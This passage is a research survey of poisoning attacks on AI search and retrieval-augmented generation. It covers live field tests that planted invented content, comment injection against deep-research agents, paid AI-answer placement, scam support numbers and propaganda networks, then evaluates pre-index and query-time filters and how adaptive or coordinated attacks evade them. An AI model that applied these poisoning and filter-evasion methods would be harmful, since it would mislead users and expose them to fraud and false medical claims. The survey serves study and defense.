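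When an agent does the searching, the attacker has to predict a language model's queries instead of a person's. This may be easier if the attacker also uses a language model. Chen, Wang and Zhang's tests found higher exposure for model-written queries, which is consistent with this, although some of the gap may be due to differences in subject matter between the two sets of queries.

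## Field tests and reported campaigns on live AI search

Public AI search tools show only the answer and the pages it cites, not all the documents they retrieve, so a test on a live tool cannot measure exposure. It can count citations, but these understate retrieval because a tool may retrieve a page without citing it. A live test does cover steps that the laboratory experiments skip, because the tool's crawler has to find the planted page and its search has to rank that page against the rest of the web.

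Researchers who plant their own pages know what they published, when, and how many queries they ran afterwards. Reports about other people's campaigns rarely include all of this.

### An invented concept on ten live tools

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten tools: ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity, Google's AI search and six Chinese services (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen). The publisher in the study has no access to any search index and can only open ordinary accounts on public websites and post there.

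In March 2026, researchers put the same 120 questions to every tool to see which websites it cites. On Wenxin, 20 websites accounted for 70.8 percent of citations. DeepSeek's citations were the least concentrated, with 20 websites accounting for 20.5 percent. Many of the most cited sites accept posts from the public. The researchers tried to post on 22 of these sites and found that 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to publishing.

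In April the researchers published 27 articles, covering the same three topics on each of nine sites. The topics were an invented engineering concept, the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and a keyboard that does not exist. Each article contained markers, such as invented names and figures, so that the researchers could recognize its content in an answer. They then asked each tool five questions per topic every day for a week and collected 1,004 responses.

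| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Responses with a citation, whole week | Responses with a citation, after the tool's first one | Responses with a marker, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | about 39% | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | about 5% | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | about 9% | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The whole-week figures by topic are estimates that assume an equal number of responses for each topic. Across all three topics, 17.5 percent of responses cited a planted article and 7.5 percent contained a marker. The two columns on the right exclude tools that never cited an article and, for the other tools, the days before the first citation. They therefore show how regularly a tool cites a page after first citing it, not how likely it is to cite one at all.

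*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) lists four tools because it counts only the English-language ones: ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity and Google's. The other four were Chinese. The English-language tools cited the remaining topics even less than the table suggests. Only Perplexity cited an article about programmers, and none of the four cited one about the keyboard.

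Doubao and Perplexity cited the invented concept on the first day. Based on the response counts, ChatGPT appears to have started citing it on about the fourth day and Yuanbao on the last day of the week-long test.

AI search tools can also cite a page without using its content. After first citing the invented concept, Grok cited it in 30 of 32 responses and repeated a marker in 17. Perplexity cited it in 13 of 35 responses and never repeated a marker. Counting citations alone would therefore overstate how much planted text reaches the reader on some tools.

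The researchers deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day and kept asking questions until the fifteenth. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept at the end. A search tool's operator can remove a poisoned document from its own index at once, but if only the author or the host website deletes the page, the tool may keep using a stored copy.

### Data voids

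A data void is a query for which little relevant material exists. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced the term in 2018 to describe a weakness of ordinary web search. A planted document then has little competition for the top k, and the answering model receives little text that could contradict it.

The planted articles were cited about eight times as often for the invented concept, which nobody had written about, as for the programmer debate, which already had extensive coverage. One would expect this gap if data voids mattered a lot.

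The keyboard fits the data-void explanation less well. Nobody had written about it either, but only three tools cited the planted article. This is likely because a data void depends on the query rather than the subject. The planted article is the only source on what an invented term means, but it competes with thousands of others when someone asks which ergonomic keyboard suits a programmer with sore wrists. Liu and colleagues asked such shopping questions, about suitability, comparisons and whether to buy. They point out that topic, competition and type of question all changed together, so their test cannot isolate one cause. It also had only one topic of each type.

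A second experiment used ten more invented topics, with one post on each of three websites and 210 responses per topic. Nine of the ten topics were each picked up by at least one tool, and 32.4 percent of all responses cited a planted post. The tools cited posts about the three consumer products (a smart door latch, a toy and a storage box) in 0 to 23 percent of responses, compared with 30 to 58 percent for the other seven topics, which included a bookstore, a television show and a photography project. This again suggests that posts about products are harder to get cited, though three products is a small sample. The storage box, which no tool cited, may have failed for an unrelated reason, since the tools seemed to have misread its name and searched for something else.

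Liu and colleagues also measured prior coverage as the share of the ten tools that could make a specific factual claim about the topic before publication. They required a share below 5 percent. With ten tools, the smallest possible share above zero is 10 percent, so every invented topic must have scored zero. For the programmer debate, they applied the measure to the markers, not the debate, and that score was also zero. This is good evidence that later appearances came from the planted articles. But because the score was the same for every topic, it cannot explain why some topics did better than others. Testing whether prior coverage explains the difference would require planting comparable claims on subjects with little, moderate and heavy coverage and asking the same kind of question about each.

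Data voids also don't explain the differences between tools. DeepSeek cited none of the planted pages in either experiment. Qwen ignored the invented concept throughout the run but cited the keyboard in 57 percent of its responses. The Decoder describes a similar split over "Kyloren syndrome", a disease that exists only in a parody scientific paper. All three tools it describes lacked genuine material on the disease, but Google's AI Overview presented it as real, Perplexity did not cite the paper, and ChatGPT's search recognized the satire.

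### Where the page appears

Liu and colleagues tested how the publishing site affects whether AI search tools use an article. They wrote five pairs of similar articles about little-visited travel destinations, and published one article in each pair on a site that the tools often cite and the other on a site that they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. The best result for a rarely or never cited site was that a tool picked up the content only after the researchers had published 20 posts. In the worst case, the tools cited none of the 40 posts on a self-hosted blog within a week.

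These topics had little competing content, so a data void is not enough if the tool's search does not return the site. The laboratory studies do not test whether a search would find the poisoned document, because they place it in the corpus from the start. An attacker who can post only on an obscure website may do much worse than those studies suggest.

Publishing on a personal website is sometimes enough to manipulate AI search. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how a journalist spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put its author first. As the title indicates, the method worked on both companies' tools. The question was an extreme data void, since nobody else had any reason to publish such a ranking. A working journalist's website may also carry more weight in search results than a new blog does. This is a single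 anecdote, and it does not conflict with the case of the blog that failed.

Publishing more articles on the same site increased citations, but with diminishing returns. With one article about an invented device, the ten tools produced 24 citations in response to five questions. With 20 articles about another invented device, they produced 128, about five times as many. Each article count was tested with a different device and publication date, so the increase may not be due to the number of articles alone. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of these articles, however many were published.

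### Safeguards for tests on the live web

Because a field test puts false text where strangers can find it, Liu and colleagues avoided topics in health, finance, politics, elections and public safety, and did not impersonate real people. They deleted the posts under their control within four weeks of each phase, searched for copies and checked whether the tools still repeated the content. They reported their findings to all ten operators, six of which acknowledged the report, and withheld the templates used to write the articles.

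Some of the researchers' material could have done more harm than these rules suggest. The articles about programmers added an invented statistic to a debate that affects people's career choices. The travel articles, which anyone planning a trip that week could have read, were about real places. Some mentioned pollution or toxic gas, although the researchers say they avoided safety and medical claims.

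In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) considered it unethical to publish any poisoned text on the live web, so they simulated that step. Their Cornell Tech study is better described as a laboratory attack on real search results, though it is often mentioned alongside field tests.

### Comments on pages that agents already read

The Cornell study concerns deep-research agents, which split a user's question into many web searches and write a report from the results. The attacker adds a short text to a public page, such as a Reddit discussion, that repeatedly appears in searches on a topic. The goal is to have the report recommend a product or business of the attacker's choice.

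The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with live Google results. Whenever a search returned the targeted page, their software added about 13 words to the snippet before the agent received it. With one targeted page per topic, the agent received the altered snippet in 57 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the agent. In those runs, 38 to 51 percent of the reports named the fictitious product or business.

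The detailed results show that the second range applies only to runs in which the agent received the snippet, although the abstract gives it as a share of all reports. Of all Co-STORM reports, 30.7 percent named the attacker's choice. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 22 percent for OmniThink and 38 percent for STORM.

Two features of the setup favored the attacker. Most questions within a topic were machine-written rewordings of a few originals, which makes it less surprising that the same pages kept coming up. The researchers also chose each target page based on which pages the agents had retrieved for those same questions. A real attacker could run similar searches but would not know the users' questions, so they might choose a page that comes up less often.

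The attack can work without a data void. It worked well on how to cancel an American cable contract, a widely discussed subject, because the altered page already ranked highly. It had almost no exposure on supplements for muscle growth or weight loss, where few public discussion pages recurred in the search results. The effect also varied by topic once agents received the snippet. They named an invented roadside assistance company in at least two thirds of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent.

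404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* (2026) describes the finding as being about the agents that power ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers did not attack either company's product and looked only at which pages the commercial research agents cite. Pages written by the public made up 12.1 percent of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. These figures suggest that this attack has an opportunity with Google's agent and a much smaller one with OpenAI's, although either agent may read pages that it does not cite.

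After an early version of the study appeared, several online communities, including a forum about medical supplements, told the researchers they had been targeted with text meant to influence AI answers, and changed their moderation. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions adapted from such forums, and the agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports. This figure is an estimate of possible damage, not a count of people who received bad advice.

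### False medical claims

Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, put a fabricated medical claim on an ordinary-looking website and got it into AI-generated answers. The technique, GEO poisoning, is named after generative engine optimization, the practice of writing web content so that AI tools will use it (Underhill, 2026, *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*). *Mapping the Attack Surface* (CloudTweaks, 2026) reports that the claim succeeded up to 98 percent of the time, with no hidden code or instructions to the model.

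The 98 percent figure describes the most successful cases, so it is weak evidence about a typical attempt. It could also be a rate for repeated runs of one question, which would measure a tool's consistency more than how many users would see the claim. Lasso has a commercial reason to lead with its highest number. The result is still plausible, because in the field tests Grok cited an invented concept in 94 percent of responses once it had found the concept.

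Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in fake scientific papers. Scientific American covered the experiment in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. As a safeguard, she made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was entirely made up. Despite these clues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity described the condition as real, and NDTV reports that researchers in India cited the fake papers in a medical journal.

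The invented name created a data void, as in the test by Liu and colleagues, but it is harder to tell how the content reached the models in this case. A tool may have fetched the papers when someone asked about the disease, which would be corpus poisoning, or the papers may have been in the model's training data. The chatbots began to answer differently after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public. That would fit live retrieval, because a search would then also return articles about the hoax, but the companies could instead have updated their models or corrected this one answer.

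### Paid placement

Liu and colleagues also found 13 companies that advertise paid visibility in AI answers, with published prices from $280 a year. They separately bought a minimal package from a provider for $14. Within 28 minutes of payment, the provider published 13 posts about a fictitious research method. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details.

The researchers made a single purchase on a topic with no competition, which is not enough to show how often such services succeed. It does show that the whole process, from payment to AI answer, can take less than two hours. Such campaigns are also difficult to recognize from outside, because the 13 posts looked like ordinary web pages and many companies buy similar services to promote real products. The provider controlled the accounts, so the researchers could only ask for the posts to be removed.

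### Fake support numbers

Several companies have reported that fraudsters get false customer-service contacts into AI answers, so people trying to reach a bank, an airline or a telephone company call a criminal instead. Queries for these contacts are easy to predict because they nearly always combine a company's name with a request for its phone number.

Gizmodo describes a report by Aurascape, an AI security company, on scam phone numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. *Dial F for Fraud*, by Graphika, which sells analysis of online threats, documents false contacts for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. AI search features sometimes listed a scam number as the place to report fraud, so the victims may have already lost money once. In April 2026, the British telecoms company Virgin Media O2 warned its customers of a similar problem, according to ISPreview's *Virgin Media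 O2 UK Warn AI Tools Directing Customers to Fake Support Lines* (2026).

Some of these queries are also data voids. Tech Edition (2025) reports that a 65-year-old man lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for the call center of Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company. Swiggy says it has no official customer phone line, so search tools have no correct number to find, and a page that offers a number has no correct one to compete with. When someone asked Google's AI Mode, it said that Swiggy mainly handles complaints in its app but also listed phone numbers.

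Such cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Estimating that would require knowing how many people ask an AI tool for a support contact and what share of them receive a fraudulent one. Virgin Media O2 reports that one in eight people in the UK have come across fake numbers online. That figure covers search results as well as AI answers, and includes people who noticed the fraud as well as those who fell for it. GB News' headline, *Millions tricked into calling fake customer service numbers, Virgin Media O2 reveals*, describes these encounters as calls.

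Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) comes closer to measuring a rate because it starts from a known number of queries. The company, which sells protection against fraudulent websites, asked four answer engines nearly 3,000 questions about the web pages of well-known brands. Some answers linked to working sites controlled by criminals, and the proportion differed between engines. Netcraft chose the questions, so these proportions don't measure how often users get such links. A few large brands probably account for most real requests, and their correct contact details are usually easy to find.

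A wrong answer also does not prove that someone planted a document. Netcraft's research in 2025 mostly turned up addresses that the models had invented and nobody was using. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency that advises companies on their visibility in search, found incorrect phone numbers in more than a third of answers in its own test, reported in *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. An investigator who finds a scam number in an answer therefore needs to trace it to a page that the tool retrieved. A citation makes that possible, but without one, the number may have come from an uncited page or from the model's training data.

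### The Pravda network

The same problems of counting and origin underlie a dispute about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about 33 percent of their responses. Later that year Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues published *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, an audit of four chatbots in which they found that 5 percent of responses repeated the network's false claims. They also found that 8 percent of responses referred to the network's websites.

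Much of the difference may come from the choice of questions. NewsGuard selected 15 false claims that the network had already spread and put each one to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 responses, 151 repeated the claim, 217 rebutted it and 82 did neither. The 33 percent is the share of responses that repeated a known false claim when a third of the prompts were written to elicit disinformation. It does not measure how often someone who asks about the news will receive Russian propaganda. NewsGuard also sells data about false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in how large the problem appears.

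Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. They conclude that data voids explain the references better than a successful attempt to manipulate the models. Both explanations can be true, since a publisher can fill a data void on purpose to manipulate the answers. Filling one by accident has the same effect, so the audit can't show what the network's operators intended. The websites have few human readers, which some researchers take as a sign that they are aimed at machines. It could equally mean that automated propaganda is cheap to produce and that most of it fails.

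NewsGuard's counts also don't establish how the false claims reached the chatbots. Only 56 of the 450 responses linked to the network's articles, which suggests live retrieval in those cases. The counts imply that at least 95 responses repeated a false claim without such a link. The chatbots could have learned those claims in training, retrieved a page without citing it, or found the same claim on one of the many other websites that carried it.

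## Filters applied before a document is indexed

An admission filter checks a document before it enters the index and accepts or rejects it. No query has retrieved the document yet, so the filter has to use its text, embedding or source. Users never see a document that the filter rejects. If the operator only scans the finished index, planted documents stay in the results until the next scan.

Most filters also reject some legitimate documents, and even a low false-positive rate can remove many of them from a large collection. Researchers often set a filter to reject 1 percent of legitimate documents. At that rate, an operator who indexes 100,000 legitimate documents would lose about 1,000. If an attacker adds ten poisoned documents and the filter catches them all, only about one in 100 rejected documents is poisoned. Reviewing all the rejected documents at two minutes each would take about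 34 hours.

### Unnatural text and long embeddings

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text looks to a language model. If the text has n tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability p_i after reading the ones before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 40 equally likely tokens.

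The passages in early attacks were mostly strings of unrelated words. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2 could distinguish ten of their attack passages from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that rejected only passages with higher perplexity than every legitimate passage. It removed their original attack passages, but their adaptive attacks kept most of their exposure.

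Perplexity filters also cannot detect falsehoods written in ordinary prose. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma set a perplexity filter to a 1 percent false-positive rate. The filter caught all of their optimized texts, which had a median perplexity of about 32,000, but none of their fluent ones. The fluent texts had a median of 33, compared with 41 for the legitimate documents.

Filters that look for suspicious content have a similar weakness. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested the four-stage content screen of Aegis, an open-source memory system for AI agents that Karunanidhi helps develop. The screen caught 83 percent of hidden instructions but accepted all 360 plainly worded false statements. These made up 1.2 percent of the stored memories and cut the agent's accuracy from 85 to 30 percent. Karunanidhi argues that better screening would not solve the problem,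 because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information outside the text.

A defense for dot-product retrievers can also limit embedding length. Zhong and colleagues kept all the passages but shortened any embedding that exceeded a fixed length. With 50 planted passages on Contriever and NQ, the best-balanced limit cut exposure in the top 20 from 99.4 to 0.6 percent, but it also lowered the retriever's ordinary accuracy from 56.7 to 53.4 percent.

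Ben-Tov and Sharif instead rejected any passage whose embedding was longer than the longest legitimate one. On Contriever-MS, this removed their original passages, but an adaptive attack still reached 9.6 percent of held-out queries on a known topic, compared with 99.9 percent for the original attack without a filter. The length filter limited the attacker much more than the perplexity filter did, although they tested the filters on different retrievers.

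### Documents that match too many queries

A hub, a document close to very many queries, can give itself away even if its text looks normal. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma test each new document against a fixed set of M reference queries. For reference query j, let τ_j be the similarity of the tenth-best document already in the corpus. The hub score of a new document d is

$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[e_d \cdot e_{q_j} > \tau_j\right]$$

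which is the share of reference queries for which d would enter the top ten. Documents with a high score go into quarantine for review.

The corpus contained 100,000 documents on finance and medicine, and the reference set contained 5,571 queries. Pathak and Sharma chose the cutoff so that the filter would reject 1 percent of a random sample of legitimate documents. The resulting cutoff was 0.0007 of the reference set, or about four queries.

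The filter caught every planted embedding meant to reach queries on all subjects. It caught at least 92.5 percent of those aimed at one topic, as long as they still reached a fifth of the topic's queries. It did slightly worse when the attack had to use actual text, with an average of 91 percent over five runs and a low of 79 percent. Detection also depends on the retriever. On E5-large, whose embeddings lie in a narrow cone, the filter caught only 58 percent of the embeddings aimed at a topic.

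The filter rejected about 1 percent of ordinary overview and definition passages, but flagged 862 of the 1,000 documents that queries retrieved most often, which are the top 1 percent of the corpus. Those 862 would make up most of the roughly 1,000 legitimate documents that the filter would reject. The insurer would therefore be more likely to lose its general leaflet on flu vaccination than a page that queries rarely retrieve. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the hub score cannot separate natural hubs from planted ones and suggest checking the source of flagged documents.

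*Adversarial Hubness Detector* describes a Cisco scanner that looks for hubs after indexing and ranks documents by how suspicious they are. In two image collections of about 5,000 items, the ten highest-ranked items included nine of ten planted hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. The researchers also scanned a million clean MS MARCO passages. Reviewing the top 0.1 percent would mean reading 1,000 harmless passages, but all of them scored below 10, while planted hubs had scored 13 to 17 in the earlier tests. A fixed cutoff could save much of that work if planted hubs score as high in a large corpus as in the small collections, which the researchers did not test.

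In another test, 15 harmless but very general items filled the top of the scanner's list and pushed out all ten hubs aimed at single topics. The scanner found the ten hubs when it counted one topic's queries at a time. Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from scoring by topic. The results are compatible because the Cisco researchers reviewed only the top ten suspects, while Pathak and Sharma flagged every document above a cutoff. The topic hubs in the Cisco test stood out from ordinary documents but ranked below the top ten.

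### A coordinated attack on one query

A hub filter works against an attacker who knows only the topic, because that attacker needs documents that match many queries. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026), Pathak and Sharma tested their own filter against an attacker who knows the exact query and so doesn't need such documents. They used the same 100,000 documents and 10,200 associated queries, about half of which served as reference queries.

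The attacker knows the target query, the retriever, the filter and the reference queries, and tries to fill the target query's top ten results with documents that each pass the filter. Ten planted embeddings took an average of 9.96 of the ten places, or 9.9 with an approximate index.

The attack also worked with ordinary text. Ten fluent documents per target passed the filter and took all ten places. The language model Qwen2.5-7B then repeated the planted claim for 88 percent of the targets, but never produced it from the clean corpus. Each document looked unremarkable because, like most legitimate documents, it was relevant to one query.

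Pathak and Sharma next examined documents uploaded together. One test looked for groups of unusually similar documents, and another for groups that matched the same reference queries. Together the tests reduced the number of places an adaptive attacker held from ten to about 4.5. Stricter settings did not lower this number further at any false-positive rate up to 10 percent. It fell to zero only when the tests flagged every legitimate upload of documents on a single topic.

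The planted documents kept more places on a general web corpus (7.8) and in a separate comparison of five retrievers (7.6 to 9.3). With about a fifth as many reference queries, they kept 88 percent of the places instead of 44 percent.

### What the proof establishes

Pathak and Sharma then asked whether a better test could succeed. They compare two kinds of upload of the same size: a coordinated attack, A, and a legitimate set of documents on one specialized topic, B. A test sees the embeddings of the uploaded documents and the reference queries, and either flags the upload or lets it pass. Their proposition states that for every such test,

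$$\text{share of attacks caught} - \text{false-positive rate} \leq \text{TV}(A, B)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under A and B. It is 0 if the two kinds of upload are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The test flagging an upload is one such event, so its probabilities under A and B differ by at most TV. If TV were 0.03, a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate could catch at most 4 percent of attacks.

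The inequality holds for any two kinds of upload, but it rules out a useful filter only if attacks and legitimate specialist uploads look nearly the same, which the proof does not establish. To support this claim, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of uploads, using the similarities within each upload, hub scores and closeness to reference queries. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, it caught 4.2 percent of attacks.

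That figure depends heavily on which legitimate uploads the attacks are compared with. The classifier perfectly separated attacks from groups of real documents on a single topic, including little-covered topics. It did no better than chance only when the legitimate uploads were artificial specialist ones, which the researchers constructed by moving the embeddings of real documents to positions the hub filter would accept. Pathak and Sharma argue that a genuine specialist uploader would produce the same pattern, but they did not measure how often this happens.

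The frequency of the constructed uploads matters because the false-positive rate is calculated over all legitimate uploads. The classifier flagged 3.8 percent of the constructed ones. If it flagged almost no other legitimate upload, the constructed ones made up about a quarter of the legitimate uploads in the test. If they had made up less than 1 percent, the operator could have rejected all of them, along with nearly every attack, and still kept the false-positive rate below 1 percent. But that would have shut out almost every specialist uploader of this kind.

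The failure of one classifier also does not prove that the distance is close to zero, since a better classifier might find a difference. The experiment is good evidence that some legitimate uploads would be very hard to tell from an attack, but weaker evidence of how well a filter would work on a real stream of documents.

The proposition does not cover tests based on a document's text, who supplied it or what users ask. The claim in the abstract, that the attack defeats every filter applied before indexing, is therefore broader than the proposition. The experiments used only retrievers that give each document a single embedding, so they do not show whether the attack works on hybrid search. The attacker also knew the exact query in every experiment, so the results do not show how well a coordinated set would get past the filter if it had to cover a whole topic.

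### A detector that sees what users ask

Pathak and Sharma instead look for planted documents after users submit queries. Their detector checks how many of a query's top ten documents are new to the index, and how many different queries retrieve those documents. In their test, the planted documents and the legitimate uploads were both new, but many queries retrieved the legitimate ones, while almost none besides the target query retrieved the planted ones.

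In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, the detector caught every attack at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Demand for a document is useful information that no admission filter has. But the difference between 4.2 and 100 percent somewhat overstates the advantage, because the legitimate uploads in this test were on subjects that users asked about. A new leaflet on a rare disease might look like an attack because it is recent and hardly anyone searches for it.

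The detector also acts later than a filter, after a query has retrieved a planted document from the index. It needs a record of recent queries, so the insurer would have to keep members' medical questions. Pathak and Sharma expect it to work less well when the target query is popular, and they leave attackers who know about the detector to future work.

### Distance from known clean documents

Another approach compares a new document with documents the operator already trusts. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, a study published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, start from a set of clean documents that answer the queries the operator wants to protect. If these have the average embedding μ, the score of a new document d is

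$$s(d) = (e_d - \mu)^{\top} \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (e_d - \mu)$$

where Σ describes how much the clean embeddings vary in each direction. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. A given deviation adds little to the score in a direction where clean documents differ widely, and a lot where they are nearly all alike. With hundreds of dimensions, estimates of Σ can be unstable, so the researchers blend the measured variation with an equal amount in every direction.

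They tested the detector mainly on their own attack, which assumes that the attacker knows the query and includes it in the planted document. Across 225 combinations of medical corpus, retriever, query set and planted information, the planted document ranked in the top two results for 58 to 100 percent of queries. The detector caught nearly all the planted documents in almost every case. It also caught more than 95 percent of the texts from *PoisonedRAG*. Embedding length worked well as a signal on Contriever but was unreliable on the other retrievers.

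Planted documents stand out because they lie closer to the query than real answers do. On Contriever, the angle between a medical question and the documents retrieved for it was about 70 degrees, not far from perpendicular.

This finding is a reason to question the constructed uploads in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, because moving legitimate embeddings to positions that suit an attack may remove the difference that Xian and colleagues rely on. Pathak and Sharma do not list Xian and colleagues' distance among their classifier's features, so it is unclear how well the classifier would detect the coordinated attack.

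Xian and colleagues set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the clean documents' scores, so 5 percent of those documents would fail the test. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 legitimate documents would lose about 5,000, five times as many as in the earlier example. The loss could be greater for documents on subjects missing from the clean set. The operator also has to predict which queries need protection, much as the attacker has to predict which to target.

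### Checks on who supplied a document

A provenance check filters documents by source, without needing to evaluate their content. The simplest version rejects everything from untrusted sources. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma note that this stops every document planted through those sources, but meets a 1 percent false-positive rate only if at least 99 percent of legitimate documents come from trusted sources. If a fifth of the insurer's documents came from the untrusted patient forum, the insurer would lose that fifth.

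*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) tested a stricter version for government services, in which each document needs a valid digital signature. The test used 200 queries, 63 planted documents and a corpus of 500 passages from NQ. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Attacker | No defense | Signatures only | Signatures and content checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
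| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider who knows the defense | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

Signatures stopped all outsiders but had no effect on insiders. The content checks, which look for contradictions between a new document and trusted ones on the same subject, stopped insiders who added documents. The full system rejected no legitimate documents. But insiders who edited existing documents succeeded for 17.5 percent of queries, because the content checks examined only new documents. Patil proposes recording a digital fingerprint of each document so that any later change can be detected.

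These results are weak evidence of how the defense would perform in a large service. The corpus was tiny, and Patil simulated the signatures, which most government documents do not yet carry. The undefended system resisted most attacks, so the defense had little to improve on. The content checks also depend on the existing corpus being clean. When about 5 percent of it was already poisoned, 5.7 percent of attacks succeeded despite the full defense.

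Legitimate updates are a problem for any list of approved documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested such a list on LightRAG, a RAG system that also builds a graph of the people, things and relationships its documents mention. Excluding passages from unlisted documents was the most effective defense in the study, but the list provides no way to tell a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment to the building rules, which may be what users need.

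The list also failed to control everything that reached the language model. When the researchers left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 cases through descriptions in the graph. All the attacks that still succeeded also reached the model through these descriptions. A provenance check therefore has to cover both a document's passages and everything the system derives from the document.

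Some systems accept documents from untrusted sources but rank them lower. Karunanidhi found that the default penalty in Aegis had no measurable effect on the attack with false statements. A larger penalty raised accuracy under attack from 32 to 70 percent when most untrusted memories were harmless but unnecessary. When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the larger penalty kept them out of the results for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4 percent. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many places untrusted documents can take in the results instead of lowering their scores, but has not built or tested this.

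## Screening documents when a query arrives

A check that runs when a query arrives can compare each retrieved document with the query and with the other results, whereas an admission filter has to judge a document before anyone has asked for it. The check usually covers five to 50 documents, so it can use far more computation on each, although the user has to wait for it to finish. Its mistakes also do less damage, because a document wrongly removed from one set of results, such as the insurer's flu leaflet, stays in the index and can still appear for the next question.

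In this section, exposure is measured after the documents are screened. Several studies report only the attack success rate, and others report how many planted documents were removed. Most of these studies test attackers who know the exact query, so their results are a poor guide to how well screening works against attackers who know only the topic.

### Rewording the query

A system can reword a query before searching, in case an attacker has fitted a document to the original wording. Chang and colleagues found that rewording reduced retrieval of the attacker's documents by less than 10 percent on most collections. When the attacker prepared for rewording, this reduction disappeared, and in some cases retrieval was higher than without the defense. They also tried hiding random words, which made almost no difference.

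Rewording the query does little because a dense retriever gives both versions of a question similar embeddings. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, saw the same effect when the planted documents contained a reworded question instead of an exact copy. Contriever still returned an average of 4.97 of the five planted documents in its top 50 on NQ. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* also reports that rewording queries gives limited protection.

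### Rejecting documents that repeat the query

Many planted documents contain a copy of the query, which makes them easy to recognize. Sung and colleagues tested a rule that rejects documents containing too many of the query's words. Rare words count for more, so the share of query q that document d covers is

$$C(q,d) = \frac{\sum_{t \in q \cap d} \text{idf}(t)}{\sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)}$$

where idf(t) is a weight that is higher the rarer word t is in the corpus. A document that contains every usable word of the query scores 1. The filter works down the top 50 results and passes on the first ten documents that score below a cutoff.

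To measure the damage to ordinary searches, Sung and colleagues used normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a standard score for the quality of a ranking. For ten results it is

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where rel_i is the relevance of the document in place i, and Z is the highest sum that any ranking could reach for that query. A perfect ranking scores 1. If the corpus holds a single relevant leaflet, the score is 1 when the leaflet comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it is not in the top ten. The reported figure is the average over all queries.

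When the attacker knew four words of each query, exposure was 94.0 percent on SciFact and 90.1 percent on NFCorpus. With a cutoff of 0.40, exposure fell to 5.3 and 0.3 percent. But the filter also rejected so many legitimate documents that nDCG on the clean corpus fell from 0.465 to 0.082 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.065 on NFCorpus, a loss few operators would accept.

A cutoff of 0.95 rejects only documents that contain nearly the whole query. It removed every planted document when the attacker had copied the full query, as expected of a rule that fits the attack so closely. The filter did little harm on SciFact, where nDCG was 0.440, but it halved nDCG on NFCorpus to 0.134, probably because the queries there are so short that good documents often contain every usable word. The insurer's filter could likewise reject a legitimate leaflet about flu shots in pregnancy whenever a member typed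 "flu pregnancy". Even during the attack, nDCG on NFCorpus was lower with the filter (0.138) than without it (0.160), so by this measure users would have been better off without the filter.

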